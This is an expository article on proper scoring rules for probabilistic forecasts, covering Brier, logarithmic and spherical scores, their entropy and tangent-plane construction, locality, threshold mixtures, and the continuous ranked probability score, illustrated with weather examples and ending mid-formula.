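# Proper scoring rules for beliefs that are more than a single number

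## What does a proper scoring rule do, and when is a belief more than one number?

A scoring rule is a formula that gives a forecast a numerical score based on what then happened. Meteorologists use scoring rules to compare forecasters and forecasting systems, and economists use them in laboratory experiments to pay people for stating what they expect. Forecasters usually know the formula in advance, so it affects what they say as well as how they rank. Under a *proper* scoring rule, forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by stating anything other than what they actually think.

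### One event, one number

Suppose a forecaster privately thinks that rain tomorrow has probability 0.7. This is the forecaster's *belief*. The *report* is the probability the forecaster states, and nobody else can check whether it matches the belief. The *score* is a penalty that depends on the report and on whether it rains, so lower is better. An organiser can instead pay the forecaster a fixed sum minus the penalty, and the reasoning stays the same.

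With squared error as the penalty, a forecaster who reports a probability r of rain is penalized (1 − r)² if it rains and r² if it stays dry. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.7 and reports it honestly, the penalty is 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Weighting these penalties by the forecaster's belief gives the *expected penalty* of the honest report, 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A report of 1 has no penalty if it rains and a penalty of 1 if it doesn't, so its expected penalty is 0.30. The expected penalty of any report r is 0.21 + (r − 0.7)², which is smallest when r = 0.7.

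Absolute error gives a penalty of 1 − r if it rains and r if it stays dry. For a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.7 − 0.4r, which is lowest at r = 1.

| Report, when the belief is 0.7 | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

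Under absolute error, a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration. The same is true for a belief of 0.51 or 0.99, so an organiser who collects the reports learns only whether each belief was above or below one half.

A rule is proper if, for every possible belief, the truthful report has an expected penalty no higher than any other report's. It is *strictly proper* if every untruthful report has a higher expected penalty than the truthful one. A rule that is proper but not strictly proper can be useless. Border points out in the course notes *Convexity and incentive design* that a constant score is proper, since a forecaster who gets the same score regardless of the report or the outcome has no reason to lie or to tell the truth. A less trivial example is a rule that gives a penalty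 of one point when the report falls on the wrong side of one half and zero otherwise. Someone who believes 0.7 has the same expected penalty whether they report 0.7 or 0.95.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* that, for a single event and any strictly proper rule, the expected penalty also increases as the report moves further from the belief in either direction. Near the belief, the increase can be tiny. Under squared error, reporting 0.75 when the belief is 0.7 adds 0.0025 to the expected penalty.

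The average penalty here is calculated from the forecaster's own belief, which may be badly mistaken. The argument also assumes that the forecaster cares only about that average. Schotter and Trevino (2013) make this assumption explicit in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, where they define a proper rule as one that gives a risk-neutral person, who values a gamble at its average payoff, a reason to report truthfully.

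### Why a score and not a bet

An older way to find out someone's probability is to make them bet. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian probabilist who held that probabilities are only personal degrees of expectation, proposed a game in which a bookie posts a price for a contract that pays 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A gambler then decides whether the bookie must buy or sell at that price, and how many contracts. A bookie who posts the price they think is fair expects to break even either way, but at any other price the gambler can choose the side on which the bookie expects to lose.

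However, the best price depends on who the gambler is. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, describe a bookie who thinks the event has probability 0.50 and is confident that the gambler puts it at 0.75. The bookie posts a price of 0.70. The gambler buys because the price is below 0.75, and the bookie has sold for 0.70 a bet they value at 0.50.

The problem gets worse if the gambler is an expert who already knows whether it will rain, a case that Schervish and colleagues work through. At any price strictly between 0 and 1, the expert picks the winning side, so a price of 0.70 costs the bookie 0.30 per contract if it rains and 0.70 if it doesn't. If the number of contracts is fixed, these losses are the absolute-error penalties from the table. A bookie who believes 0.7 does best by posting a price of 1, and one who believes 0.3 does best by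 posting 0. An onlooker can again learn from the price only whether the belief is above or below one half.

De Finetti removed the gambler by having the forecaster state a probability and take a squared-error penalty once the weather is known. Seidenfeld and colleagues note that "there is no opponent", so the forecaster has nobody to outguess. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that de Finetti regarded the change as a better way to measure something the person already had in mind, not as a new definition of probability. Dawid, in *Bruno de Finetti’s Objectivity*, stresses that de Finetti, despite his hostility to objective probability, accepted that one forecaster could be better than another and wanted to use proper scoring rules to determine which was better.

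A forecaster can have reason to misreport a belief even without an opponent. Schervish and colleagues mention penalties paid in a currency whose value depends on the outcome. If the currency is worth twice as much when it rains, a forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 0.7 and is penalized by squared error does best to report about 0.82, because the same penalty costs more when it rains.

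Bets can also expose inconsistent sets of probabilities, and squared error detects the same inconsistencies. Suppose someone gives 0.6 to rain and 0.7 to no rain. As a bookie, they can be made to pay 1.30 for two contracts, one that pays 1 if it rains and one that pays 1 if it doesn't. Exactly one contract pays, so they lose 0.30 whatever the weather. As a forecaster, they get a total squared error of 0.65 if it rains and 0.45 if it doesn't. Reporting 0.45 and 0.55 instead would have given lower errors in both cases, 0.605 and 0.405. De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows a certain betting loss exactly when some other set has a lower squared error in every outcome. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, show that under mild conditions this equivalence also holds for other strictly proper rules.

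### Where the rules came from

Forecasters issued probabilities long before anyone had a sound way to grade them. Border traces the practice to Western Australia in 1905, and quotes an American critic who complained of "the bewildering complication of uncertainties". Grading became a problem because forecasters learned to exploit the grades. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) of the US Weather Bureau described forecasters "hedging" or "playing the system", since predicting how a forecast will affect the score is often easier than predicting the weather.

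Brier's remedy was the squared error, summed over all the classes. With two classes, rain and no rain, it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the one-event penalty above. Brier tried it on actual forecasts for ten days, three of them rainy, and they scored 0.19. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day would have scored 0.42. Forecasting no rain with certainty every day would have scored 0.60, despite being right on seven of the ten days.

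It is debatable whether Brier proved the rule proper. His article shows that a forecaster who gives the same probabilities every time scores best by matching them to how often each class occurred. The algebra is the same as for a belief of 0.7, with a frequency in place of the belief. Border finds the argument hard to follow and credits I. J. Good with a proof, since Good showed in 1952 that a logarithmic rule is strictly proper. Stated as a penalty, Good's rule is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who holds a belief of 0.7 and reports it honestly has an expected penalty of about 0.61, while a report of 1 brings an infinite penalty if the day stays dry.

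In 1956 J. McCarthy described every strictly proper rule in terms of convex functions, without proof. Hendrickson and Buehler gave the full proof in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971). In the same year, the statistician L. J. Savage generalised de Finetti's squared error to a class of rules for events.

De Finetti's place in the sequence is less certain. He said he had "invented" the rule now named after Brier, and *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Cooke, 2022) dates scoring rules to his 1937 work. But on Berkovitz's reading, de Finetti's 1937 essay still treated it as "trivial and obvious" that bets reveal a person's probability, and he turned to the score in later writings. Meteorologists tend to leave him out. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), for example, trace the concept of a proper score back at least to a 1968 article by Winkler and Murphy.

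### Beliefs that do not fit in one number

Rain or no rain needs one probability. Most of what a forecaster thinks about tomorrow needs more.

The simplest belief that is more than one number is a list of probabilities over several outcomes, say 0.6 for a dry day, 0.3 for rain and 0.1 for snow. Brier's formula applies to such a list without changes. If it rains, the penalty is 0.6² + (1 − 0.3)² + 0.1² = 0.86.

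When a belief is about a quantity, the list of probabilities becomes a curve. Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules*, gives the example of tomorrow's noon temperature in Cambridge, where a full belief assigns a probability to every range of temperatures. The quantity can also be a waiting time. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, study forecasts of when an event will happen, where the forecast, the observation or both may stop at a fixed cut-off. If the event has not occurred by then, the observation is only "later than that". Some forecasters can give only single values, as in WxChallenge, a contest that students, academics and professionals across the United States have played since 2005. Lawson (2025) reports that earlier attempts to add probabilities failed, partly because organisers struggled to make them accessible to everyone and to combine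 scores in different units.

A belief about several quantities or events together requires a joint distribution. Suppose two forecasters agree that each of two towns has a 50% chance of rain. One thinks a single front will soak both towns or miss both, so she gives a 50% chance that both get rain. The other thinks the storm will hit exactly one town, so he gives that outcome no chance. Their disagreement shows up only in the probabilities they give to the four combinations (both wet, both dry, and the two mixed cases).

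A *second-order belief* is a probability distribution over what the right probability is. Suppose one forecaster says 70% for rain because it rained on 70% of the days just like this one in a long record. Another says 70% because that is the average of two equally trusted computer models, one giving 50% and the other 90%. Both give the same probability, but they differ in how sure they are of it. (Experimental economists, including Schotter and Trevino, use "second-order beliefs" to mean beliefs about other people's beliefs.) De Finetti would have objected to the idea of a distribution over the right probability because, as Berkovitz explains, he denied that a personal probability is a guess at some true one, and he assigned probabilities only to things that someone could verify.

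The last form is a *set of probabilities*, which for one event is often a range. The forecaster allows every value between, say, 60% and 80% and gives none more weight than another. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) begin *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* by asking what it means to say that the chance of rain is between 20% and 30%. The public is familiar with such forecasts, yet Mitchell and Ferro (2017) knew of no earlier work on checking imprecise forecasts against outcomes.

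The definition of "proper" is hard to apply when a belief is a range, because the forecaster has no single expected penalty to minimize. Under squared error, a forecaster with the range 60–80% who reports 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.25 if the probability is 60% and 0.17 if it is 80%. Reporting 0.8 would give 0.28 and 0.16. Each report is better at one end of the range, and the forecaster has no weights for averaging the two ends. Asking for the range itself doesn't solve the problem, because Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper score in the form of a single real number exists for such reports. Betting doesn't solve it either, because a bookie who may post separate prices for buying and selling, and who faces the expert gambler, can avoid any loss by offering to buy at 0 and sell at 1. Those prices are the *vacuous* report, the range 0–100%, from which an onlooker learns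 nothing.

### Many numbers, one observation

All these cases are hard because the report may be very detailed, but usually only one outcome is observed. A joint forecast of rain or no rain in ten towns covers 1,024 possible patterns, and only one of them occurs the next day. Even a single forecast of a 70% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong when it rains. Over a long series of forecasts, an observer can compare the stated probabilities with how often the events happened, as Brier did with 85 rain forecasts, but many forecasts concern something that will happen only once.

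A score can still work on one observation because the forecaster has to report before the outcome is known, and so must weigh the penalty under each possible outcome by its probability. With a well-chosen formula, a change in any of those probabilities changes the best report. Scoring the forecast on one storm can therefore be enough to make a forecaster state all 1,024 numbers honestly.

The same reasoning limits what a scoring rule can do with second-order beliefs. The two forecasters who both say 70%, one from long records and the other from two models that give different probabilities, could each report a full second-order belief and receive any penalty that depends only on that report and on whether it rains. Both give rain a probability of 0.7, so any given report has the same expected penalty for each of them. Any report that is best for one is therefore also best for the other, even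 though their second-order beliefs differ.

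## How can one score draw out a whole list of probabilities?

A forecaster thinks tomorrow will be dry with probability 0.5, rainy with probability 0.3 and snowy with probability 0.2. The organiser wants all three numbers but will see only one kind of weather. Under Brier's squared error, the forecaster minimises the expected penalty by reporting all three honestly. Infinitely many other formulas have this property, and all of them can be constructed by choosing a suitable curved surface and reading the penalties off its tangent planes. McCarthy and Savage found this for finite lists of outcomes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives a rigorous version that also covers forecasts of quantities.

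### What an honest forecaster expects to lose

The surface is the rule's *entropy*, the expected penalty of a truthful report as a function of the belief. Under squared error for a single event, someone who believes the probability is p and reports it expects a penalty of p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). This is 0.21 when p is 0.7, 0.25 when p is 0.5, and zero when p is 0 or 1.

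The entropy of a proper rule is always *concave*, meaning that its graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points. The forecaster who says 70% because two equally trusted models give 50% and 90% has an expected squared error of 0.21. If the forecaster first learns which model is right, the belief becomes 50% or 90%, with an expected error of 0.25 or 0.09, which averages 0.17. Under any proper rule, news like this cannot raise the expected penalty, because the forecaster could ignore it and still report 70%, with the same expected penalty as before, and reporting the new belief must do at least as well. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, prove concavity in general with the same argument.

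McCarthy's 1956 paper was titled "Measures of the value of information", and the drop from 0.21 to 0.17 is the value of a piece of information. McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter that Shannon, the founder of information theory, had placed the paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy*.

### Penalties from tangents

For a single event such as rain, the entropy of squared error forms an arch over the beliefs from 0 to 1. The straight line that touches the arch at 0.7 has a height of 0.21 there and a slope of 1 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.4. At the right-hand edge, where rain is certain, the line's height is 0.21 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is the penalty for a report of 0.7 when it rains. At the left-hand edge, where a dry day is certain, its height is 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is the penalty for the same report when it stays dry.

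With three outcomes, the possible beliefs fill a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one kind of weather, and the entropy is a dome over the triangle. A report picks out a point in the triangle and so a plane that touches the dome above that point. The heights of the plane above the three corners are the three penalties. In symbols, let H be the entropy, r the report, and hᵢ the slope of H at r as the i-th probability increases. The penalty when outcome i happens is

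H(r) + hᵢ − (r₁h₁ + r₂h₂ + r₃h₃).

The proof that honesty is best takes three steps:

1. For a fixed report r, the expected penalty is the average of the three corner heights, weighted by the forecaster's belief p. Because the plane is flat, this average is the height of the plane above p.
2. A dome that curves everywhere lies below each of its tangent planes except at the point where they touch. So the height of the plane above p is at least H(p), and it equals H(p) only if r = p.
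3. H(p) is the expected penalty of the truthful report, so any other report has a higher one.

This construction produces every proper rule. Under any proper rule, each report has fixed penalties and therefore its own plane. The truthful report's plane meets the entropy at the forecaster's belief, and no plane passes below the entropy there, because no report does better than the truth. Every plane is therefore tangent to the entropy. The theorem requires only a mild condition, which Gneiting and Raftery call regularity. Penalties must be finite, except when an outcome happens that the forecaster gave zero probability.

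For a strictly proper rule, the dome must have no straight stretches. The rule with a one-point penalty for a report on the wrong side of one half fails this condition, because its entropy is a tent with two straight sides that meet at one half. Every report above one half has the same line, which runs along the whole right-hand side. Absolute error fails more badly. Its best expected penalties form the same tent, but the line for a report of 0.7 touches the tent only at a belief of one half, and at a belief of 0.7 it is 0.12 above the tent.

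### The cost of a misreport

The *divergence* is the extra expected penalty for reporting r while believing p. In the picture, it is the vertical gap above p between the dome and the plane for r. Mathematicians call such a gap a *Bregman divergence*, after Lev Bregman, who introduced it in 1967 for problems in optimisation. Ziegel points out that McCarthy had the idea about ten years earlier.

How much a small misreport raises the expected penalty depends on how sharply the dome bends near the belief. If the organiser adds 0.1 to every forecaster's penalty on snowy days, the dome and its tangent planes tilt together, so the gaps between them stay the same and nobody has a reason to change a report. Doubling every penalty doubles the gaps but doesn't change the best report. Waghmare and Ziegel therefore treat rules that differ only in these ways as equivalent.

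A divergence is usually not symmetric. Under the logarithmic rule for one event, reporting 0.99 while believing 0.5 adds 1.61 to the expected penalty, but reporting 0.5 while believing 0.99 adds only 0.64. Savage showed that for a yes/no event, a symmetric divergence must be a multiple of the squared difference between belief and report, so squared error is essentially the only symmetric rule.

### A menu of bets

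Chambers, Healy and Lambert (2019), in *Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences*, describe a scoring rule as a menu. Each item is a list of payoffs, one for each outcome, and the forecaster's report is only a label for the item they choose. Here are five items from the menu under Brier's rule, with penalties in place of payoffs.

| Report (dry, rain, snow) | Penalty if dry | Penalty if rain | Penalty if snow | Expected penalty at belief (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
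|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.000 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.260 | 0.860 | 1.260 | 0.640 |
| (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.380 | 0.780 | 0.980 | 0.620 |

The item labelled (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is safe because its penalty is the same in any weather. It is at the top of the dome, where the tangent plane is level. Every other item is a bet, with gains and losses measured against the safe item. Choosing (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) wins 0.287 if the day is dry, and loses 0.113 if it rains and 0.313 if it snows. Someone who holds those probabilities expects to gain 0.047 from this bet, more than from any other item on the menu.

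If two forecasters both give a dry day a probability of 0.5 but disagree about rain and snow, they value the same bets differently and so choose different ones. Chambers and colleagues add that forecasters need not be aware that they have probabilities. An organiser can offer the bets without labelling them with probabilities and work out a forecaster's belief from the bet chosen.

### Three rules from three domes

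For the *quadratic* rule, the entropy is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, and its slopes are hᵢ = −2rᵢ. Substituting these into the tangent formula gives a penalty of 1 − 2rᵢ + (r₁² + r₂² + r₃²) when outcome i happens. Multiplying out Brier's sum of squared errors gives the same expression.

The *logarithmic* rule comes from Shannon's entropy, which is minus the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm. Its slopes are hᵢ = −ln rᵢ − 1. In the tangent formula the sums cancel and leave only −ln rᵢ, which is Good's rule from 1952.

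The *spherical* rule, which Waghmare and Ziegel trace to psychology, treats a list of probabilities as an arrow whose length is the square root of the sum of their squares. Its entropy is 1 minus that length. For a report r, the slope for outcome i is −rᵢ/(length of r), and the penalty if that outcome happens is 1 − rᵢ/(length of r). The expected penalty is 1 minus the product of the length of the belief's arrow and the cosine of the angle between belief and report. It is smallest when the two arrows point the same way. Because the probabilities in every list add up to 1, this happens only when the report matches the belief.

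The forecaster who believes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) might report (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) instead because rain and snow are hard to tell apart. The logarithmic rule's divergence is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.25) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.25), or about 0.0547 − 0.0446 = 0.0101. The quadratic rule's divergence is the sum of the squared differences, 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

| Rule | Penalty when outcome i happens | Extra expected penalty in general | Extra expected penalty in the example |
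|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −ln rᵢ | sum of pⱼ ln(pⱼ/rⱼ) | 0.010 |
| Quadratic | 1 − 2rᵢ + sum of rⱼ² | sum of (pⱼ − rⱼ)² | 0.005 |
| Spherical | 1 − rᵢ/(length of r) | length of p − (sum of pⱼrⱼ)/(length of r) | 0.004 |

These extra expected penalties are small, and their sizes depend on the units. Doubling every quadratic penalty would raise 0.005 to 0.010 without changing any incentive. But changing the units does not affect how the extra penalty varies, in relative terms, from one belief to another. Suppose the belief is (0.5, 0.49, 0.01) and the forecaster reports (0.5, 0.499, 0.001), which makes snow seem ten times less likely. The extra expected penalty is 0.00016 under the quadratic rule and 0.014 under the logarithmic rule, nearly ninety times as much, compared with twice as much in the earlier example. The ratio is larger here because the logarithmic dome bends very sharply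 near the edges of the triangle, while the quadratic dome bends equally everywhere.

Any other strictly concave function gives another strictly proper rule. Gneiting and Raftery describe a *pseudospherical* family, which replaces the squares in the spherical rule with another power greater than 1. These rules, suitably rescaled, approach the logarithmic rule as the power falls towards 1.

### Rules that use only the probability of what happened

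Suppose tomorrow is dry. A forecaster who reported (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has a quadratic penalty of 0.380, and one who reported (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) has 0.375. Both gave a dry day the same probability, but their penalties differ because they divided the rest differently between rain and snow, neither of which happened. Under the logarithmic rule both have a penalty of 0.693.

A rule is *local* if the penalty depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only strictly proper local rule with a smooth formula, apart from versions of it that multiply all penalties by a positive constant and add a fixed amount for each outcome. Gneiting and Raftery credit the result to Bernardo, who proved it for continuous quantities in 1979, and Border sets the version for finite lists as an exercise.

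Let s(x) be the penalty for having given probability x to what happened, and s′(x) its rate of change. Suppose a forecaster starts from the truthful report and moves a tiny amount of probability from snow to rain. The expected penalty changes in proportion to the probability of rain times s′ at that probability, minus the same product for snow. If the truthful report is the best one, this change must be zero, so x × s′(x) must be the same for rain and snow, and likewise for any other pair of outcomes.

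The product of x and the score's slope at x must therefore be equal at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the belief (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and at 0.5 and 0.25 for the belief (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Both beliefs contain 0.5, so the product is the same at all four values. Other lists link every other probability in the same way, so the product is constant. The slope is then a negative constant divided by x, which makes the score a negative multiple of log x, plus a constant. Waghmare and Ziegel also find that the product must be constant, using the tangent formula.

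The argument needs a third outcome. If the only outcomes are rain and no rain, the belief (0.7, 0.3) ties 0.7 to 0.3, but no belief ties 0.7 to 0.6. Every rule for two outcomes is local, because the probability given to one outcome fixes the probability of the other. Squared error, for example, gives a penalty of (1 − x)² whether or not it rains, where x is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

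The local penalty 1 − x, where x is the probability reported for the outcome that occurs, rewards exaggeration with three outcomes as it does with two, where it equals absolute error. Someone who believes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) expects a penalty of 0.62 from reporting honestly and 0.50 from reporting (1, 0, 0). A local and strictly proper rule for three outcomes must use the logarithm, so its penalty grows without limit as x approaches zero.

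Researchers disagree about whether locality is desirable. Bernardo argued that only the probability near the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery find this debatable, since atmospheric scientists often want to give credit for near misses. Whether to give such credit matters most for forecasts of quantities.

### Yes/no rules as mixtures of simple decisions

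For a single yes/no event, there is another way to describe every proper rule. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) develops it from a decision about whether to carry an umbrella. With an umbrella, Alice loses 1 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry; without one, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. If she thinks rain has probability x, she expects to lose 2 − x with the umbrella and 4x without it, so she should carry it when x is above 2/5.

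She loses at least 1 whenever it rains, whatever she chooses. Beyond this, going without an umbrella in the rain loses her 3, and carrying one on a dry day loses her 2. Dividing these two losses by their total gives 3/5 and 2/5. Her probability of rain is then scored with a penalty of 3/5 if it rains and her probability was 2/5 or less, 2/5 if it stays dry and her probability was above 2/5, and zero otherwise. This rule is proper because reporting her own probability leads to the choice she thinks best. It isn't strictly proper, because reporting 0.5 or 0.9 leads to the same choice.

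Any decision between two actions has some threshold q. The matching penalty is 1 − q for failing to act when the event happens and q for acting when it doesn't. The entropy of such a rule is a tent with its peak at q. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that proper rules for a yes/no event are weighted mixtures of these threshold rules. If m(q) is the weight on threshold q, a report of r has a penalty equal to

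- the integral of (1 − q)m(q) over thresholds from r to 1, if the event happens;
- the integral of q·m(q) over thresholds from 0 to r, if it doesn't.

Schervish and colleagues later stated the theorem in terms of penalties. Their version assumes that a certain and correct forecast has no penalty, that reports strictly between 0 and 1 have finite penalties, and that the formula has no awkward jumps. Gneiting and Raftery note that the tangent construction covers a somewhat larger class of rules. A mixture is strictly proper exactly when every interval of thresholds, however short, has some weight. If an organiser gave no weight to thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, a forecaster with a belief of 0.5 would expect the same score from any report in that range.

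The weight at each threshold is the negative of the entropy's second derivative there, which measures how sharply the entropy curve bends. Squared error has a weight of 2 at every threshold. The logarithmic rule has a weight of 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at one half and about 101 at 0.01. The spherical rule's weight is largest at one half, where it is about 2.8, and falls to 1 at either end.

A misreport changes the action only at thresholds between the belief and the report. At each such threshold q, the wrong action raises the expected loss by the difference between q and the belief p. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.9 takes the wrong action at every threshold from 0.7 to 0.9. Squared error gives each threshold a weight of 2, so these losses add up to 0.04. That equals the expected penalty of 0.25 for reporting 0.9 minus the 0.21 for reporting 0.7.

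Levinstein interprets squared error as an average loss of money. Suppose someone can buy a contract that pays $2 if it rains, at a price drawn at random between $0 and $2, with every price equally likely. A person who acts on a probability of r buys whenever the price is below 2r dollars. On average, this person ends up worse off than someone who knows the weather in advance, by (1 − r)² dollars if it rains and r² dollars if it doesn't.

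Levinstein uses this to answer a philosophical question about how to measure the accuracy of a belief. The idea of accuracy alone gives no obvious reason to reject absolute error, which seems a natural measure. But someone who doesn't yet know which decisions they will face, and who judges a probability by the losses it is likely to cause, will end up using a proper rule. The argument assumes that this person already has a single probability and maximises expected utility, and that neither the belief nor the action affects whether the event happens.

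The threshold description extends to a list of outcomes when the rule for the list is a sum of one-event rules. Brier's rule for dry, rain and snow is the sum of three squared errors, one for each event, so it is a mixture of simple decisions about each event. The logarithmic rule for a list is not a sum of this kind. Adding up three one-event logarithmic penalties gives a different rule, which is also strictly proper but isn't local, because its penalty depends on the probabilities given to outcomes that didn't happen. On a dry day, the penalty would be 1.273 for the report (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and 1.269 for (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), although both give dry weather a probability of 0.5.

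## How is a forecast of one or several quantities scored?

A list of probabilities cannot fully describe a belief about tomorrow's noon temperature, because the temperature can take infinitely many values. If a forecaster spreads belief smoothly over a range, each exact value has probability zero, so Good's logarithmic penalty would be infinite whatever the temperature turned out to be. The forecaster can instead report a *density*, a curve whose area over any interval is the probability of that interval, or a *cumulative distribution function* (CDF), which gives, for each value, the probability that the quantity is at or below it. Densities and CDFs need different scores.

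### Scoring the height of a density

The logarithmic penalty for a density is minus the natural logarithm of its height at the observed value. The *standard normal* distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, has a height of 0.399 at 0 and 0.0044 at 3, so the penalties for those outcomes are 0.92 and 5.42. The penalty is negative when the height exceeds 1. A report spread evenly over a tenth of a degree has a height of 10, and its penalty is −2.3 if the temperature falls in that range. The sign doesn't affect incentives. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit divides every height by 1.8 and adds 0.59 to every forecaster's penalty.

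The rule is strictly proper for densities, as it is for lists. Reporting a density r while believing p raises the expected penalty by the integral of p × ln(p/r), which is never negative and is zero only when the two densities agree (Lindgren, 2026, *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*).

Dropping the logarithm rewards exaggeration, as it does for lists. In an example from Gneiting and Raftery, the penalty is minus the height of the forecast density at the observed value. A forecaster with a standard normal belief then expects a penalty of −0.28 from reporting it honestly and a lower penalty, −0.38, from reporting a uniform distribution between −0.5 and 0.5.

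A scoring rule for quantities is proper only for a stated class of beliefs. For the logarithmic rule, that class is beliefs with a density. Beliefs about rainfall often fall outside it. For example, a forecaster may give a 60% chance to exactly zero millimetres, but a density gives zero probability to any single value.

Rounding causes a less obvious failure. If the thermometer records whole degrees, a forecaster can squeeze the probability around each whole number into a spike 0.001 degrees wide. This makes the density 1,000 times as high at every value the thermometer can show, and the penalty falls by 6.9 whatever the temperature. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a 2005 forecasting contest, the Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge. The trick doesn't contradict the theorem, because a belief about a whole number has no density. An organiser can avoid the problem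 by scoring the probabilities of the whole degrees as a list or by scoring the CDF.

### Adding up squared errors over every threshold

*The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions* (Matheson and Winkler, 1973) criticizes density scores because they depend on the density at the exact outcome and ignore how much probability lies nearby. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees. Two forecasters each gave a 1% chance, spread evenly, to the range from 19.5 to 20.5. The first spread the remaining 99% between 21 and 25 degrees, and the second spread it between 40 and 44. Both receive a logarithmic penalty of 4.6, although the first was nearly right.

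Their solution starts from a yes/no question. The organiser picks a threshold u and asks whether the temperature will be at or below it. The forecaster's CDF already contains the answer, R(u), and the organiser can score it by squared error. A forecaster who doesn't know which threshold the organiser will pick does best to be honest at all of them. The penalty would still depend heavily on an arbitrary choice of u, so Matheson and Winkler add up the squared errors over all thresholds. They published the method in 1976 as *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*. The result is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). For a reported CDF R and an observed value y, it is

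CRPS = ∫ (R(u) − 1{y ≤ u})² du,

where 1{y ≤ u} equals 1 if y is at or below u and 0 otherwise. On a graph, the reported CDF climbs from 0 to 1, while a perfect forecast would jump from 0 to 1 at y. At each threshold the gap between them is R(u) to the left of y and 1 − R(u) to the right, and the penalty is the total area under the squared gap.

For example, suppose a forecaster reports that every temperature from 10 to 20 degrees is equally likely. If the temperature is 15, the area under the squared gap is 0.42 on each side of 15, so the CRPS is 0.83 degrees. If the temperature is 20, the whole area lies to the left of 20, and the CRPS is 3.33 degrees.

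The proof that honesty is best applies the algebra of a single rain forecast to each threshold. At threshold u, a forecaster with belief F has an expected squared error of F(u)(1 − F(u)) + (R(u) − F(u))². Adding this up over all thresholds gives

expected CRPS = ∫ F(u)(1 − F(u)) du + ∫ (R(u) − F(u))² du.

The first integral is the entropy and doesn't depend on the report. The second is the divergence, which is zero only if the reported CDF matches the belief. Matheson and Winkler describe the two parts as rewarding expertise and honesty.

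They also let the organiser weight some thresholds more than others, so that forecasters take more care over the values that matter most. If the weight is split equally among a finite set of thresholds, the rule becomes the *ranked probability score*, which the meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed in 1969 for ordered categories. A similar sum of logarithmic penalties can fail because it may be infinite. If a forecaster rules out all temperatures below 10 degrees and the day reaches only 8, every threshold between 8 and 10 adds an infinite penalty.

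### The same score as a distance

There is another way to write the CRPS, and it is often easier to compute:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the reported distribution, and E is the average over such draws. So the penalty is the average distance from a draw to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws.

The two forms agree because the distance between two values is the length of the interval of thresholds between them. An expected distance is therefore the integral, over all thresholds u, of the probability that u separates the two values. A threshold u separates X from y with probability R(u) if y is above u, and with probability 1 − R(u) otherwise. It separates X from X′ with probability 2R(u)(1 − R(u)), and half of that is R(u)(1 − R(u)). Subtracting this half from the first probability gives R(u)² if y is above u and (1 − R(u))²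 otherwise, which are the squared gaps in the integral form.

The subtracted term makes the rule proper. Without it, the forecaster would do best to put all the probability on the median, the value that the temperature is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The term offsets part of the penalty for spreading out the probability, and the factor of one half makes the offset exactly large enough that the forecaster does best by reporting the spread they believe.

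If a forecaster reports a single value with certainty, the subtracted term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error. The CRPS therefore has the same unit as the quantity, such as degrees or millimetres, and an organiser can compare a full distribution directly with a single-value forecast. In the example with the outcome of 20 degrees, the two forecasters with equal logarithmic penalties have CRPS values of 2.3 and 20.9 degrees.

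For a normal report with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average distances have an exact formula. With z = (y − μ)/σ, it is

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ],

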